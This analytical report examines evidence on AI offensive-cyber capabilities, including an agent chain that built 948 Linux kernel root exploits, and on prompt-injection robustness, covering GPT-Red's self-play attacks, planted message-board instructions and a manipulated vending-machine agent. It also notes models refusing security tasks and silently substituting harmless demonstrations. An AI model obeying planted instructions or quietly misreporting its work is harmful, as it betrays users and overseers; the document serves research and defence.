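For refusals alone to explain the gaps, GPT-5.5 would have to refuse only 4 per cent of the tasks on CyberGym, 10 per cent on SEC-bench Pro and 34 per cent on ExploitGym. Astra would have to refuse 21 per cent of the web tests. The small gaps are therefore easy to explain by refusals, but the large gap on ExploitGym would require the general model to refuse a third of the tasks in a test designed for security research.

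Refusals on that scale do happen in controlled tests. RemoteExploitBench's targets include widely used business software such as GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins. Astra scored zero on it entirely because of refusals, so that test can't be used to compare the two models' skill.

A fair comparison of the two models uses only tasks that the general model attempted. OpenAI's statement about Astra suggests that the company made this kind of comparison, which is the strongest reason to think that GPT-6 Cyber is more skilled as well as more willing. The result still depends on what counts as an attempt. An agent might study a program for an hour and then decline to write the exploit, or settle for a harmless demonstration without saying so. If the scorer counts such a run as an attempt, the result still partly reflects refusals rather than skill.

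### Longer reasoning and changing tests

In its August tests, OpenAI ran each model at the highest reasoning level available to the public. It notes that GPT-5.6-Cyber tended to reason longer and use more tokens than Sol. The comparison therefore didn't hold reasoning effort constant.

Extra effort can produce gains of about the size reported. A model that solves 30 per cent of tasks in one attempt would solve up to 51 per cent with two independent attempts at each. But repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way. If they were as closely correlated as those of gpt-oss in the study by Wallace and colleagues, a second attempt would raise the score to only about 36 per cent. That 6-point gain is still about as large as GPT-5.5-Cyber's on SEC-bench Pro. This is only a rough guide to what doubling the effort might do, because thinking for longer isn't the same as trying again.

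Training a model to persist benefits customers who would not otherwise have asked for more effort. But if Sol could match GPT-5.6-Cyber with the same number of tokens, the gain would come from persistence rather than greater security knowledge. Plotting each model's score against the tokens it used would distinguish the two explanations. The ExploitBench results are a hint of what such a plot might show, since Sol's lead was smaller at the higher limit than at the lower one.

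Comparisons between months are even less reliable. OpenAI built a new version of ExploitGym for its August tests, with stricter isolation and monitoring, and GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on it. Yet GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored 39.5 per cent in June, and OpenAI later gave GPT-5.6-Cyber's score as 32.1 per cent. If that later score came from the August version, GPT-5.5-Cyber must have scored more than 7.4 points lower on it than in June. The new version may have been harder, or it may have removed ways of scoring points that the old one allowed.

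OpenAI's direct comparison found that security models improved between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but comparing the June and November ExploitGym scores would give the opposite result. ExploitGym scores are useful within one announcement but can mislead across announcements, because a change in the test version can affect scores more than a change of model.

Irregular, the company that tested Astra for OpenAI, compares models only if they were tested at the same time and on the same snapshot, which freezes the tasks, software versions and scoring rules. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that its test uses real, current systems, which change as vendors fix flaws and researchers publish them. Results from June and September aren't comparable even on an identical snapshot, because a flaw that was secret in June may be public by September.

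The design also guards against contamination, which may affect security models in particular because their training may well include more published material on known flaws than general training does. Recalling that material would raise their scores without showing greater skill. FrontierCyber plants no flaws and supplies no attack route, though some tasks use older software with known weaknesses. It marks those tasks separately because finding an unknown flaw and exploiting a known one are different skills. The August results suggest that a single total would hide differences between the two.

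An outside test still needs enough tasks to detect a small difference. Irregular compared Astra and Sol on 226 challenges. If two equally good models each solved about 36 per cent of a set that size, and their results were independent, chance alone could separate their scores by up to nine points at the 95 per cent confidence level. Comparing the models task by task on the same challenges would narrow that range, but a four-point lead would still be hard to establish, and a security model's advantage may be no larger.

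OpenAI ran most of these comparisons itself, on tests it had partly written. It also chose which results to announce and had a product to sell. It reported two losses in August, which makes the gains more believable, but its tests could still resemble the model's training even if it reported every score honestly.

### What 948 Linux exploits can show

According to ETV Bharat's report on the November announcement, GPT-6 Cyber produced working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of Linux, the operating system underneath Android phones and most cloud services. That is 5.7 times the 166 that GPT-5.6 Sol had managed with the same testing system. We can't credit the whole increase to specialist training, because GPT-6 Cyber wasn't built from Sol.

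The missing figure is the number that Astra would have reached under the same conditions. Call it *A*:

$$\frac{948}{166} = \frac{A}{166} \times \frac{948}{A}$$

The first factor on the right is the gain from a newer general model, and the second is the gain from security training. If security training helped as much on Linux as on the web test, where recall rose by a factor of 1.26, Astra would have produced about 750 exploits, and the newer generation would account for most of the increase. According to Irregular, Astra solved 86 FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 34, a ratio of about 2.5. If that ratio held for Linux, Astra would have produced about 420 exploits, and security training would have more than doubled the total. Either ratio could be different for Linux, so the true split may fall inside or outside this range.

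The way OpenAI produced the exploits makes a large multiple easier to reach than it may seem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes a chain of agents, which worked through these steps:

1. One group of agents chose the parts of the kernel that an ordinary user can reach, about 7 per cent of the code.
2. A second group searched that code and proposed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
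3. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of them in isolated virtual machines.
4. Exploit-writing agents took the most promising ones and produced 1,169 programs that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.
5. OpenAI grouped the programs that relied on the same flaw, which left 948 distinct flaws.

Gains at each stage multiply. If a newer model proposed 1.8 times as many real leads, reproduced 1.8 times as large a share of them, and exploited 1.8 times as large a share of those, the final count would be 5.8 times as high. The total of 166 is therefore consistent with Sol being either moderately weaker at every stage or unable to do one particular step. Results for each stage would show which, as checkpoints do in a simulated attack.

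The total also depends on the budget and the counting rules. The October run cost $1.21 million, about $1,280 for each distinct flaw with a working exploit. Even with the same system, Sol may have had a different budget or searched a different version of the kernel. In an early run, agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of those exploits used a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI then tightened the rules and added an independent check. If it counted Sol's exploits before that change, the two totals follow different standards.

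Business Today reports that only 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. The total is a better measure of exploit writing, and the 588 figure is a better measure of discovery.

The figure of 166 for Sol is also somewhat uncertain. Help Net Security gives 166 as the size of a sample of exploits that OpenAI examined, in which it found ten techniques that were new to outside experts. The match may be a coincidence, and a total of 166 for Sol is consistent with ETV Bharat's statement that the newer model exploited more than five times as many flaws. But the number could be mislabeled in one of the two reports.

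OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber, the security model from Sol's generation, found more than 400 flaws that could lead to higher privileges in "a popular operating system kernel". This doesn't show that specialist training more than doubled Sol's result, because OpenAI's announcement didn't name the kernel, which may not be Linux, and it counted flaws, while Sol's 166 are working exploits.

### An advantage that newer general models can overtake

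GPT-5.5-Cyber's gain over GPT-5.5 in percentage points was more than three times as large on ExploitGym as on CyberGym, but GPT-5.5 had far fewer failures left to fix on CyberGym. The gains are more even when measured as a share of GPT-5.5's failures. Security training removed 21 per cent of them on CyberGym, 18 per cent on both SEC-bench Pro and ExploitGym, and 12 per cent on the November web test. These reductions are useful, but they leave most of the failures in place, and four tests are too few to show that security training generally has an effect of this size.

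The August losses don't fit such a simple estimate, because the specialist model wasn't better at every part of the work. Training helped GPT-5.6-Cyber find severe flaws and write exploits, but left it worse than Sol at reporting them and at solving ExploitBench within 300 turns. Some of this may come from its longer reasoning, since a model that explores more thoroughly will reach a turn limit sooner. Rewarding exploits more than explanations may also have contributed.

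General progress can quickly cancel the advantage of specialist training. Sol, which had no specialist security training, did better on OpenAI's discovery and reporting test than GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous generation's security model. Sol also did better in the Linux work. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* quotes OpenAI's report as crediting GPT-5.5-Cyber with 24 exploits, one-seventh of Sol's total. The two runs may have had different budgets or software, and TechRadar thought the report read like guerrilla marketing for the newest model. Still, only a very large difference in conditions could account for the whole gap.

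AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) confirms a similar jump between Sol and Astra on AISI's hardest simulated network. In OpenAI's published comparisons between a security model and its own parent, the parent already solves between a quarter and four-fifths of the tasks, and the security model solves somewhat more. None of these comparisons shows a change from never to always solving the tasks that both models attempted.

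Those averages could still hide a few new abilities. Some of the 13.55 points that GPT-5.5-Cyber gained on ExploitGym might come from tasks that GPT-5.5 would fail a thousand times in a row, and the rest from tasks that it would solve on a second or third try. Outsiders can't easily find out by sampling GPT-5.5 repeatedly, because it would refuse some of the attempts. OpenAI could take a version of GPT-5.5 trained not to refuse and run it several hundred times on each task that only GPT-5.5-Cyber solved.

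## How much of the gain comes from general ability, agent software and longer runs?

Hacking agents have improved a great deal without specialist security training. The same model does better when it gets more attempts, more turns or better instructions. New general models have also improved on their predecessors by more than OpenAI's security models have improved on the models they were trained from. But a new general model may differ from the old one in both pre-training and post-training, and OpenAI's comparisons between generations don't separate the effects of the two.

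### Eight hours of computing, spent five ways

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compares how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent through training and through other methods, using eight GPU-hours (equivalent to running one H100 processor for eight hours) costing less than $36. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. The attacker could use anything the agent learned from its own attempts, but no stronger model, human advice or published solutions.

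The team split 90 high-school tasks from InterCode-CTF into 54 for practice and 36 for the test. The original agent solved 58 per cent of the test tasks in a single attempt of up to 20 turns.

| Use of the budget | What changes | What 8 GPU-hours allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Number of fresh starts | Up to 33 attempts of 20 turns, or 5 of 50 turns | Higher scores, with shrinking returns |
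| More turns | Length of each attempt | 40 turns, for 2.53 GPU-hours | Higher scores up to 40 turns, then no further gain |
| Revised prompts | Instructions after each failure | Up to 15 rounds | The largest gain, more than 40% |
| Revised workflow | How the agent plans and uses tools | About three rounds | Better single attempts, but erratic progress |
| Self-training | The model's weights | One training run and a test, for 7.1 GPU-hours | Better at every number of attempts tested |

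To revise a prompt, the model read the record of its latest failure and wrote itself a short note listing one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. This worked better than retrying the same number of times with an unchanged prompt. If the gain of more than 40 per cent is relative to the original score, as the wording suggests, the agent solved at least 81 per cent of the tasks. But the gain is measured against a single attempt, while the agent with revised prompts had up to 15, so part of the gain comes from trying again.

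Further attempts help less and less. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which the score followed roughly this curve, where *a* and *b* are positive numbers:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx e^{-a k^{-b}}$$

A starting score of 58 per cent gives *a* = 0.545. If *b* were 0.5, ten attempts would raise the score to 84 per cent, and 33 attempts would raise it to 91 per cent. The first nine extra attempts would add 26 points, and the next 23 would add only 7.

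Longer attempts reached a limit for a different reason. The agent often got stuck repeating the same command, and long runs also filled its context window. Better software could fix both problems without any training, for instance by trimming the agent's record of old steps.

For self-training, the model ran through the practice tasks once and succeeded 33 times. The team fine-tuned it on those successes for five passes, or about 60 weight updates, and it then did better than the original on the test tasks. After ten passes, it scored higher on the practice tasks when given one attempt, but its attempts had become less varied, and it fell behind when given many. The only new information in this training was the checker's verdict on which attempts had worked, so the training probably made successful habits more common instead of teaching new ones.

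### When sampling does as well as training

If the original model can match the trained one when given extra attempts, training has only reduced the number of attempts needed. That may still be worth paying for, because an attacker pays for training once but would have to pay for the extra attempts on every target.

Whether compute is better spent on training or on more attempts depends on the number of targets. In this study, collecting the practice attempts and fine-tuning took 5.98 GPU-hours, while one pass through the 36 test tasks took 1.12. The compute used for training could therefore have covered about five more attempts at every task. With 3,600 tasks, one pass would take about 112 GPU-hours, and training would add only 5 per cent to that. An attacker with thousands of targets could reasonably choose training over more attempts.

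Repeated attempts also require a target that the attacker can reset. Wei and colleagues give the example of a login page that locks the account after several failures. The attacker may get one chance there, so only preparation and a longer run can help.

The study is limited as evidence about post-training because its starting model had already learned to follow instructions and write code, so the comparison leaves out all the training between the base model and that point. It tested a very light form of training, and Wei and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might achieve more. Each of the 36 test tasks is worth 2.8 points, so small differences between the methods mean little.

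### A model that Anthropic didn't train to hack

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a general-purpose model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, call it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks and that its security skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

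This claim is about the subjects Anthropic trained the model on, and doesn't establish which stage of training produced the skill. Developers often teach coding, reasoning and long tasks through reinforcement learning. If Anthropic did so here, post-training may have contributed a great deal to an ability nobody intended to train. But better pre-training also improves coding and reasoning. With good tools and many attempts, the base model might have been able to do most of this hacking, or hardly any of it.

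Even if the claim is true, the model had probably seen security material, because pre-training text normally includes vulnerability reports and published exploits. Ordinary programming also teaches some of the skills of hacking, so Anthropic could honestly say that it set no security tasks even if many of its coding tasks were useful practice for hacking.

Some of the test results fit Anthropic's explanation. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag tasks but significant improvement on multi-step attack simulations. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, were most concerned that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of exploits and combine them into complete attacks. A model with better general autonomy should improve most on long tasks like these, but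 so should one that became slightly more reliable at each step for any other reason, including security training.

Small models trained in software engineering scored poorly on security, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic. Those models had trouble following basic instructions outside their usual format, and Mythos Preview's training was probably much broader. Whether coding skill transfers to hacking may depend on whether the model keeps its other skills.

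Anthropic could measure what the base model contributed by giving it the same tools and tasks as the finished model, after lightly training it to use the tools. The claim matters most to developers who hope to avoid building a capable attacker, because if Anthropic is right, leaving security tasks out of post-training isn't enough.

### Jumps between general models

OpenAI's general models have also improved quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives CTF scores for GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025. The later comparisons, between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, come from OpenAI's announcement, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Irregular.

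| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CTF tasks | GPT-5: 27% | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 76% |
| ExploitBench | Sol: 78.5% | Astra: 100% |
| FrontierCyber | Sol: 34 of 226 | Astra: 86 of 226 |
| SRE-Bench, reverse engineering, four attempts | Sol: 68.7% | Astra: 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench, mostly unknown flaws | Sol: 1 of 22 | Astra: 10 of 22 |
| CyScenarioBench, long attacks, average success | Sol: 27% | Astra: 59% |
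| Irregular's evasion tasks, average success | Sol: 51% | Astra: 52% |

The CTF score nearly tripled in three months. That short gap doesn't rule out a new round of pre-training, because the two release dates don't show when OpenAI began work on either model. OpenAI doesn't say in its post whether the two models share a base model. Wei and colleagues note that OpenAI scored two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini, on whether any of 12 attempts succeeded. If it scored GPT-5 the same way, bad luck on a single attempt can't explain the low starting score.

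Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is less informative than it looks. The test gives a model five attempts at each of 41 known flaws in V8, and awards full marks for a flaw if any attempt runs code of the attacker's choosing. A score of 100 per cent therefore doesn't mean that Astra succeeds every time. The flaws are also old enough for Astra to have read about them. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that.

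OpenAI therefore built a second version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public more recently (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra still succeeded much more often than Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws. Results were similar on SRE-Bench, which uses privately written programs. Memorised material may have raised Astra's ExploitBench score, but it can't account for the whole improvement.

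Longer runs can't explain Astra's advantage over Sol either. On SRE-Bench, Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol. Irregular estimated that, at the same price per token, each of Astra's successes cost about a third as much as Sol's. Longer reasoning may, however, explain some of GPT-5.6-Cyber's advantage over its parent model.

Irregular sorts FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty. Sol solved 14 per cent of the easy ones, 15 per cent of the medium ones and 17 per cent of the hard ones, while Astra solved 63, 30 and 39 per cent. Neither solved any of the seven challenges in the top band. If Sol had mainly lacked advanced security knowledge, it should have done much better on the easy challenges than on the hard ones. Its similar scores on the easy, medium and hard challenges suggest a more general problem, such as stopping too soon or losing track of a plan. The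 difficulty labels may also be a poor guide to what models find hard.

Greater general ability hasn't improved every skill. Irregular's evasion tasks test whether a model can avoid detection by security and monitoring tools, which is the skill an attacker would most need on a defended network. Astra did no better than Sol on these tasks, and in an earlier round Sol scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.5, at 56 per cent against 54.

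Sol's FrontierCyber score rose by about five points between two snapshots of the benchmark, possibly without any change in the model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, just under 10 per cent. On the later snapshot, which Astra also took, Sol solved 15 per cent. The challenges had changed by then, and the agent software may have too, since Irregular reports the success rate of whichever scaffold works best. The 23-point gap between Sol and Astra comes from the same snapshot and is too large to dismiss as an effect of test conditions.

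Agent software probably played a larger part when OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a hardened browser without human guidance, with up to 64 subagents working in parallel. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. OpenAI's account doesn't include a matching run by Sol, so it can't show how much the subagents contributed.

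None of these gains can be credited to post-training alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". The system card's training section describes reinforcement learning but doesn't name a base model, and the card's safety overview says OpenAI changed the pre-training data mix to improve alignment. Astra and Sol therefore probably didn't start from the same base model. Even if they did, Astra could have had more continued pre-training, which counts as post-training only under the broader definition.

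### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's simulated networks test whether a model can combine its skills over a long attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step range with a planted route. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second, finishing it in 2 of 10 attempts. Sol later finished it in 7 of 10.

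Sol's higher score than GPT-5.5 on this range is weak evidence that Sol had gained a new ability. Each model made only ten attempts, and if the two were equally good, a gap at least this wide would arise about 7 per cent of the time. Even a real difference could come from a small improvement on each step. With 32 equally difficult and independent steps, raising the success rate per step from about 95 to 99 per cent would be enough. Irregular judged Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5 overall, and GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws that Sol found.

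The Last Ones was also an easy target. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI as saying that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that a model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

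AISI meant Zero Energy, from December 2026, to be much harder. It spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond the goal of gaining administrative control of the research section.

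In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended one more. Sol never succeeded. The models had no internet access in any run.

This is the sharpest change between two general models in any of these tests, but it doesn't meet the standard for a fundamental change. If Sol also had 12 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 22 per cent, and the final score doesn't show which steps it failed.

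AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses about unfamiliar services and design experiments to test them, which it had not seen on any of its earlier ranges. This looks more like general research skill than recall of known attacks, and a model could learn it in many fields besides security.

The two Astra models differed mainly in speed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Their names are only weak evidence that they share a base model. If they do, the later training made an existing ability cheaper to use, at least on this range.

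The caveats about GPT-6 Astra's runs also apply to GPT-6.2 Astra's. AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards, nobody was responding to alerts, and the misconfigured router in effect started the models inside the network. The network was also small, had no real users, and ran entirely on the company's premises, which Help Net Security notes is unusual today.

The faulty starting position makes the absolute result less impressive, because the models could skip getting past the outer machines. The fault matters less for the comparison with Sol if Sol had the same advantage. AISI plans to correct it and test attacks from outside and inside separately.

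AISI nevertheless regards the results as a minimum, because better agent software, a larger budget or human help could improve them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Sol and Astra can be thought of as two corners of a square.

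| | Sol's post-training | Astra's post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Sol's base model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported |
| Astra's base model | Not reported | GPT-6 Astra |

Testing the other two combinations of base model and post-training would show how much Astra gained from each stage. If Sol's base model could solve Zero Energy with Astra's post-training, the new post-training would be enough to explain Astra's success. If Astra's base model could solve it with Sol's post-training, the new base model would be enough. Only OpenAI could run this test, and it would be expensive at that scale.

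Outsiders could run a more detailed version on an open-weight base model. They would train eight copies, one for each possible combination of three kinds of reinforcement learning: coding, long tasks outside security, and security. Copies with less of this training would do unrelated exercises so that all eight get the same number of updates. Every copy would also get the same light training in using tools, since the one with no special training might otherwise fail only because it couldn't issue a command properly.

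Measuring the effect of agent software, or the scaffold, requires two conditions. In the first, all eight copies would use the same scaffold. In the second, each copy would revise its own scaffold on separate practice tasks, with an equal budget, much as the agent did in the study by Wei and colleagues. A stronger model may write itself a better scaffold, and comparing the two conditions would show how much of the gain from better scaffolds is due to the model.

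Giving each copy the same token budget also matters, but testing at only one budget could be misleading. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so every copy might fail at a limit of 10 million, which would hide differences between them. Testers should record scores at several limits, as well as scoring each step and sampling the untrained copy repeatedly.

Even a perfect version of this experiment might not give each cause a fixed share of the gain. Suppose that four of the copies, none with security training, got these scores:

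| | No long-task training | Long-task training |
|---|---|---|
| No coding training | 2% | 8% |
| Coding training | 6% | 25% |

Coding training alone adds 4 points and training on long tasks alone adds 6, but together they add 23, so 13 points depend on having both. Coding training therefore adds 17 points to a model that has already learned to sustain long tasks. Averaging over the two possible orders credits coding with 10.5 points and long tasks with 12.5, but that split is a convention. Hacking seems likely to depend on both skills in this way, because an agent has to understand the code and also keep working until the attack is complete.

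The testing would be affordable. Twelve runs on a range like Zero Energy for each of the eight copies, with both kinds of scaffold, would cost about $82,000 at GPT-6 Astra's median price. Training the copies would probably cost more. The main obstacle at present is finding an open-weight model strong enough to succeed at all, since the copies can't be compared if they all score zero. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. The experiment would need one released with its base version, as K2-Horizon was.

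## Can post-training make a model hard to attack?

Post-training can make a model much harder to manipulate, and some of this resistance extends to attacks not included in its training. But results vary widely between tests. On one test, one in 2,000 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. On another, the model followed planted instructions about half the time. Later training can also weaken this resistance.

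### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker gets a model to follow instructions it should ignore. A user can try this directly by telling the model to override the rules of the product they are using. Someone else can do it indirectly by hiding instructions in an email, file or web page that an agent reads while working for its user. An indirect injection might make the agent send the user's private files to a stranger.

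To resist injections, developers teach models an *instruction hierarchy*. Built-in system instructions rank highest, followed by those of the business that built the product, then the user's. Text from websites and tools ranks lowest. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking one.

Jailbreaks are probably harder to train against than prompt injections. A criminal and a security researcher may ask for the same exploit in the same words, and the model is supposed to help only the researcher. But an agent summarising an email rarely has a good reason to follow instructions in it.

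### Training against the worst attack

Researchers first developed adversarial training for small image classifiers. It aims for weights that hold up against the worst attack anyone is allowed to make:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \ell(\theta; x, a)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary task, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of allowed attacks, and the loss $\ell$ is high when attack $a$ works. For each task, the trainer looks for the attack with the highest loss, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the average of these losses across tasks.

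Nobody can find the strongest possible attack on a language model, because even one page of text allows more possible attacks than any search could cover. Trainers therefore use the best attacks they have, which may come from people, other models or real incidents. The trained model may be no better than it was before at resisting the kinds of attack they missed.

Suppose three kinds of attack each work 60 per cent of the time, and training cuts the success rate of two of them to 1 per cent but doesn't affect the third. If only one in 20 attacks in a test is of the third kind, the measured success rate will be about 4 per cent. An attacker who discovers the third kind will still succeed 60 per cent of the time.

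### Training a model to attack

Collections of human attacks are small, and a model can learn to resist their particular patterns without becoming much harder to attack in general. OpenAI therefore built GPT-Red, a model trained to find new attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a method called self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders train against each other:

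1. The training software picks a task, a defender, something the attacker may alter (such as one search result) and a goal (such as making the defender leak simulated private data).
2. The attacker tries attacks on the defender, looks at the responses and revises its approach.
3. Automatic checks reject a final attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
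4. The defender continues its task with the final attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task, and training then updates both models.

Because the defender has to finish its task, it can't do well just by refusing everything.

In smaller experiments, attacks succeeded more often whenever the attacker found a new approach, then less often as the defender learned to resist it. Defenders trained against a learning attacker improved faster, and were more robust on separate tests, than defenders trained against an attacker that didn't learn. Later versions of the attacker also did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, while attackers trained against a defender that didn't learn mostly got better at beating that defender.

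An attacker trained against only one model often settled on a narrow class of attacks, but one trained against nine different models learned to probe each for its own weaknesses. The attacks that beat one model didn't always work on the others.

For the full-scale run, OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much compute as it had for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a shorter announcement with the same title, explains that the company keeps the attacking model internal so that outsiders can't use its skills.

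### Did GPT-Red gain a new ability?

MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that OpenAI began with a model that "had not been trained as a hacker". The model, GPT-5.5, had no specialist security training, but it already did well on tests of finding software flaws. It had probably also seen many prompt injections, because OpenAI had used forerunners of GPT-Red to train each new production model since GPT-5.2 (according to the paper) or GPT-5.3 (according to the announcement). GPT-5.5 would have been learning to resist these attacks, but it could also have learned something about writing them by reading them.

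GPT-5.5 was a capable attacker before the new training. The team tested it on scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people had tried to attack AI agents. With one attack and no chance to practise, it roughly matched the human competitors. It did much better when it could try its attacks on the defender first. GPT-Red did better still, and OpenAI reports that it succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for the humans. Part of that gap comes from practising on the defender, which had also helped GPT-5.5.

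In a fairer comparison, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red used the same software to try to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red succeeded at harder ones. So training improved GPT-Red's performance, but the team ran each model only three times. GPT-5.5 might have solved the harder scenarios with several hundred attempts.

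GPT-Red also succeeded against a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation of the agent, GPT-Red got the live one to cut a price, order a new product and cancel another customer's order.

An early version of GPT-Red found a class of prompt injection that OpenAI's researchers had not seen before. However, an attack can be new to researchers without requiring a new ability from the model. MIT Technology Review adds that outside researchers found a very similar attack around the same time. GPT-5.5 might also have occasionally produced this kind of attack before it was trained to attack.

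The order in which attacks appeared is more suggestive. Simple attacks appeared early in training, while stronger and more complex ones, including the new class, appeared only later. We would expect this if training built on earlier successes, as it did when a small model learned to solve the Manufactoria puzzles. OpenAI could test this by sampling the starting model several thousand times and counting how often it produced the new class of attack. If it almost never did, the case for a new ability would be strong.

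### How robust is GPT-5.6?

The answer depends heavily on who wrote the attacks and when.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Human attacks saved from the 2025 competition | 0% |
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| New indirect injections by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Below 4% |
| The strongest attacks GPT-Red had found | Below 23% |
| Attacks and kinds of task left out of training | 11% to just under 50% |
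| Attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 arenas, 15 attempts per scenario | 27.0% |
| Instructions planted on a message board | 52% |

The score of zero is the least informative, because those attacks were written for older models. GPT-Red's new attacks on the same scenarios did slightly better. GPT-5.6 had much more trouble with attacks collected in 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. However, the attacker also had more chances, with 15 attempts per scenario.

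The tests on material left out of training are the best evidence that GPT-5.6 learned a general resistance to attacks. The team ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also left out one data set from each area and all coding-agent tasks. During training, GPT-5.6's resistance on these tests rose to between just over 50 and 89 per cent. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors. But GPT-Red wrote both halves of the ranked set, so a different attacker might have found weaknesses that neither half exploited.

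The message-board result comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. An agent doing a browsing task could find a board with instructions to act improperly, such as by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke the behaviour, so it doesn't show how often Sol would fail in ordinary use. But a determined attacker would also keep revising their attack, so the test may be a better guide to what one could achieve.

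A model can also resist attacks by doing less, for example by ignoring everything it reads online. OpenAI checked for this. It reported that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and did not find that the model resisted attacks by refusing legitimate requests.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests used attacks written in advance. Real attackers can study the finished model and then choose their attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, report that stronger attacks of this adaptive kind got past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. The advantage of moving second follows from a general inequality:

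$$\max_{a}\,\min_{\theta}\; \ell(\theta, a) \;\le\; \min_{\theta}\,\max_{a}\; \ell(\theta, a)$$

A developer who must choose a model's weights before the attacker chooses an attack never has a lower loss than one who can choose the best weights against an attack that has already been chosen, and often has a much higher loss. Releasing a model resembles the first situation, while testing it on old attacks resembles the second.

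The GPT-Red experiments compared two attackers that had the same number of tries against a defender. One started over each time, and the other revised its attack after each response. The adaptive attacker succeeded more often, and its advantage was greatest when both had many tries.

OpenAI's later scores for indirect injections average over individual attempts. OpenAI reports that resistance rose from 96.23 per cent to 99.79 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, so failures fell about eighteenfold. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed would be 98 per cent against the earlier model and 19 per cent against Astra. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better than this estimate, while one who keeps repeating the same idea will probably do worse.

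In Gray Swan's tests, attackers with 15 attempts per scenario also succeeded less often against Astra (8.5 per cent) than against Sol (27.0 per cent). Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on, so training may not account for all of the improvement.

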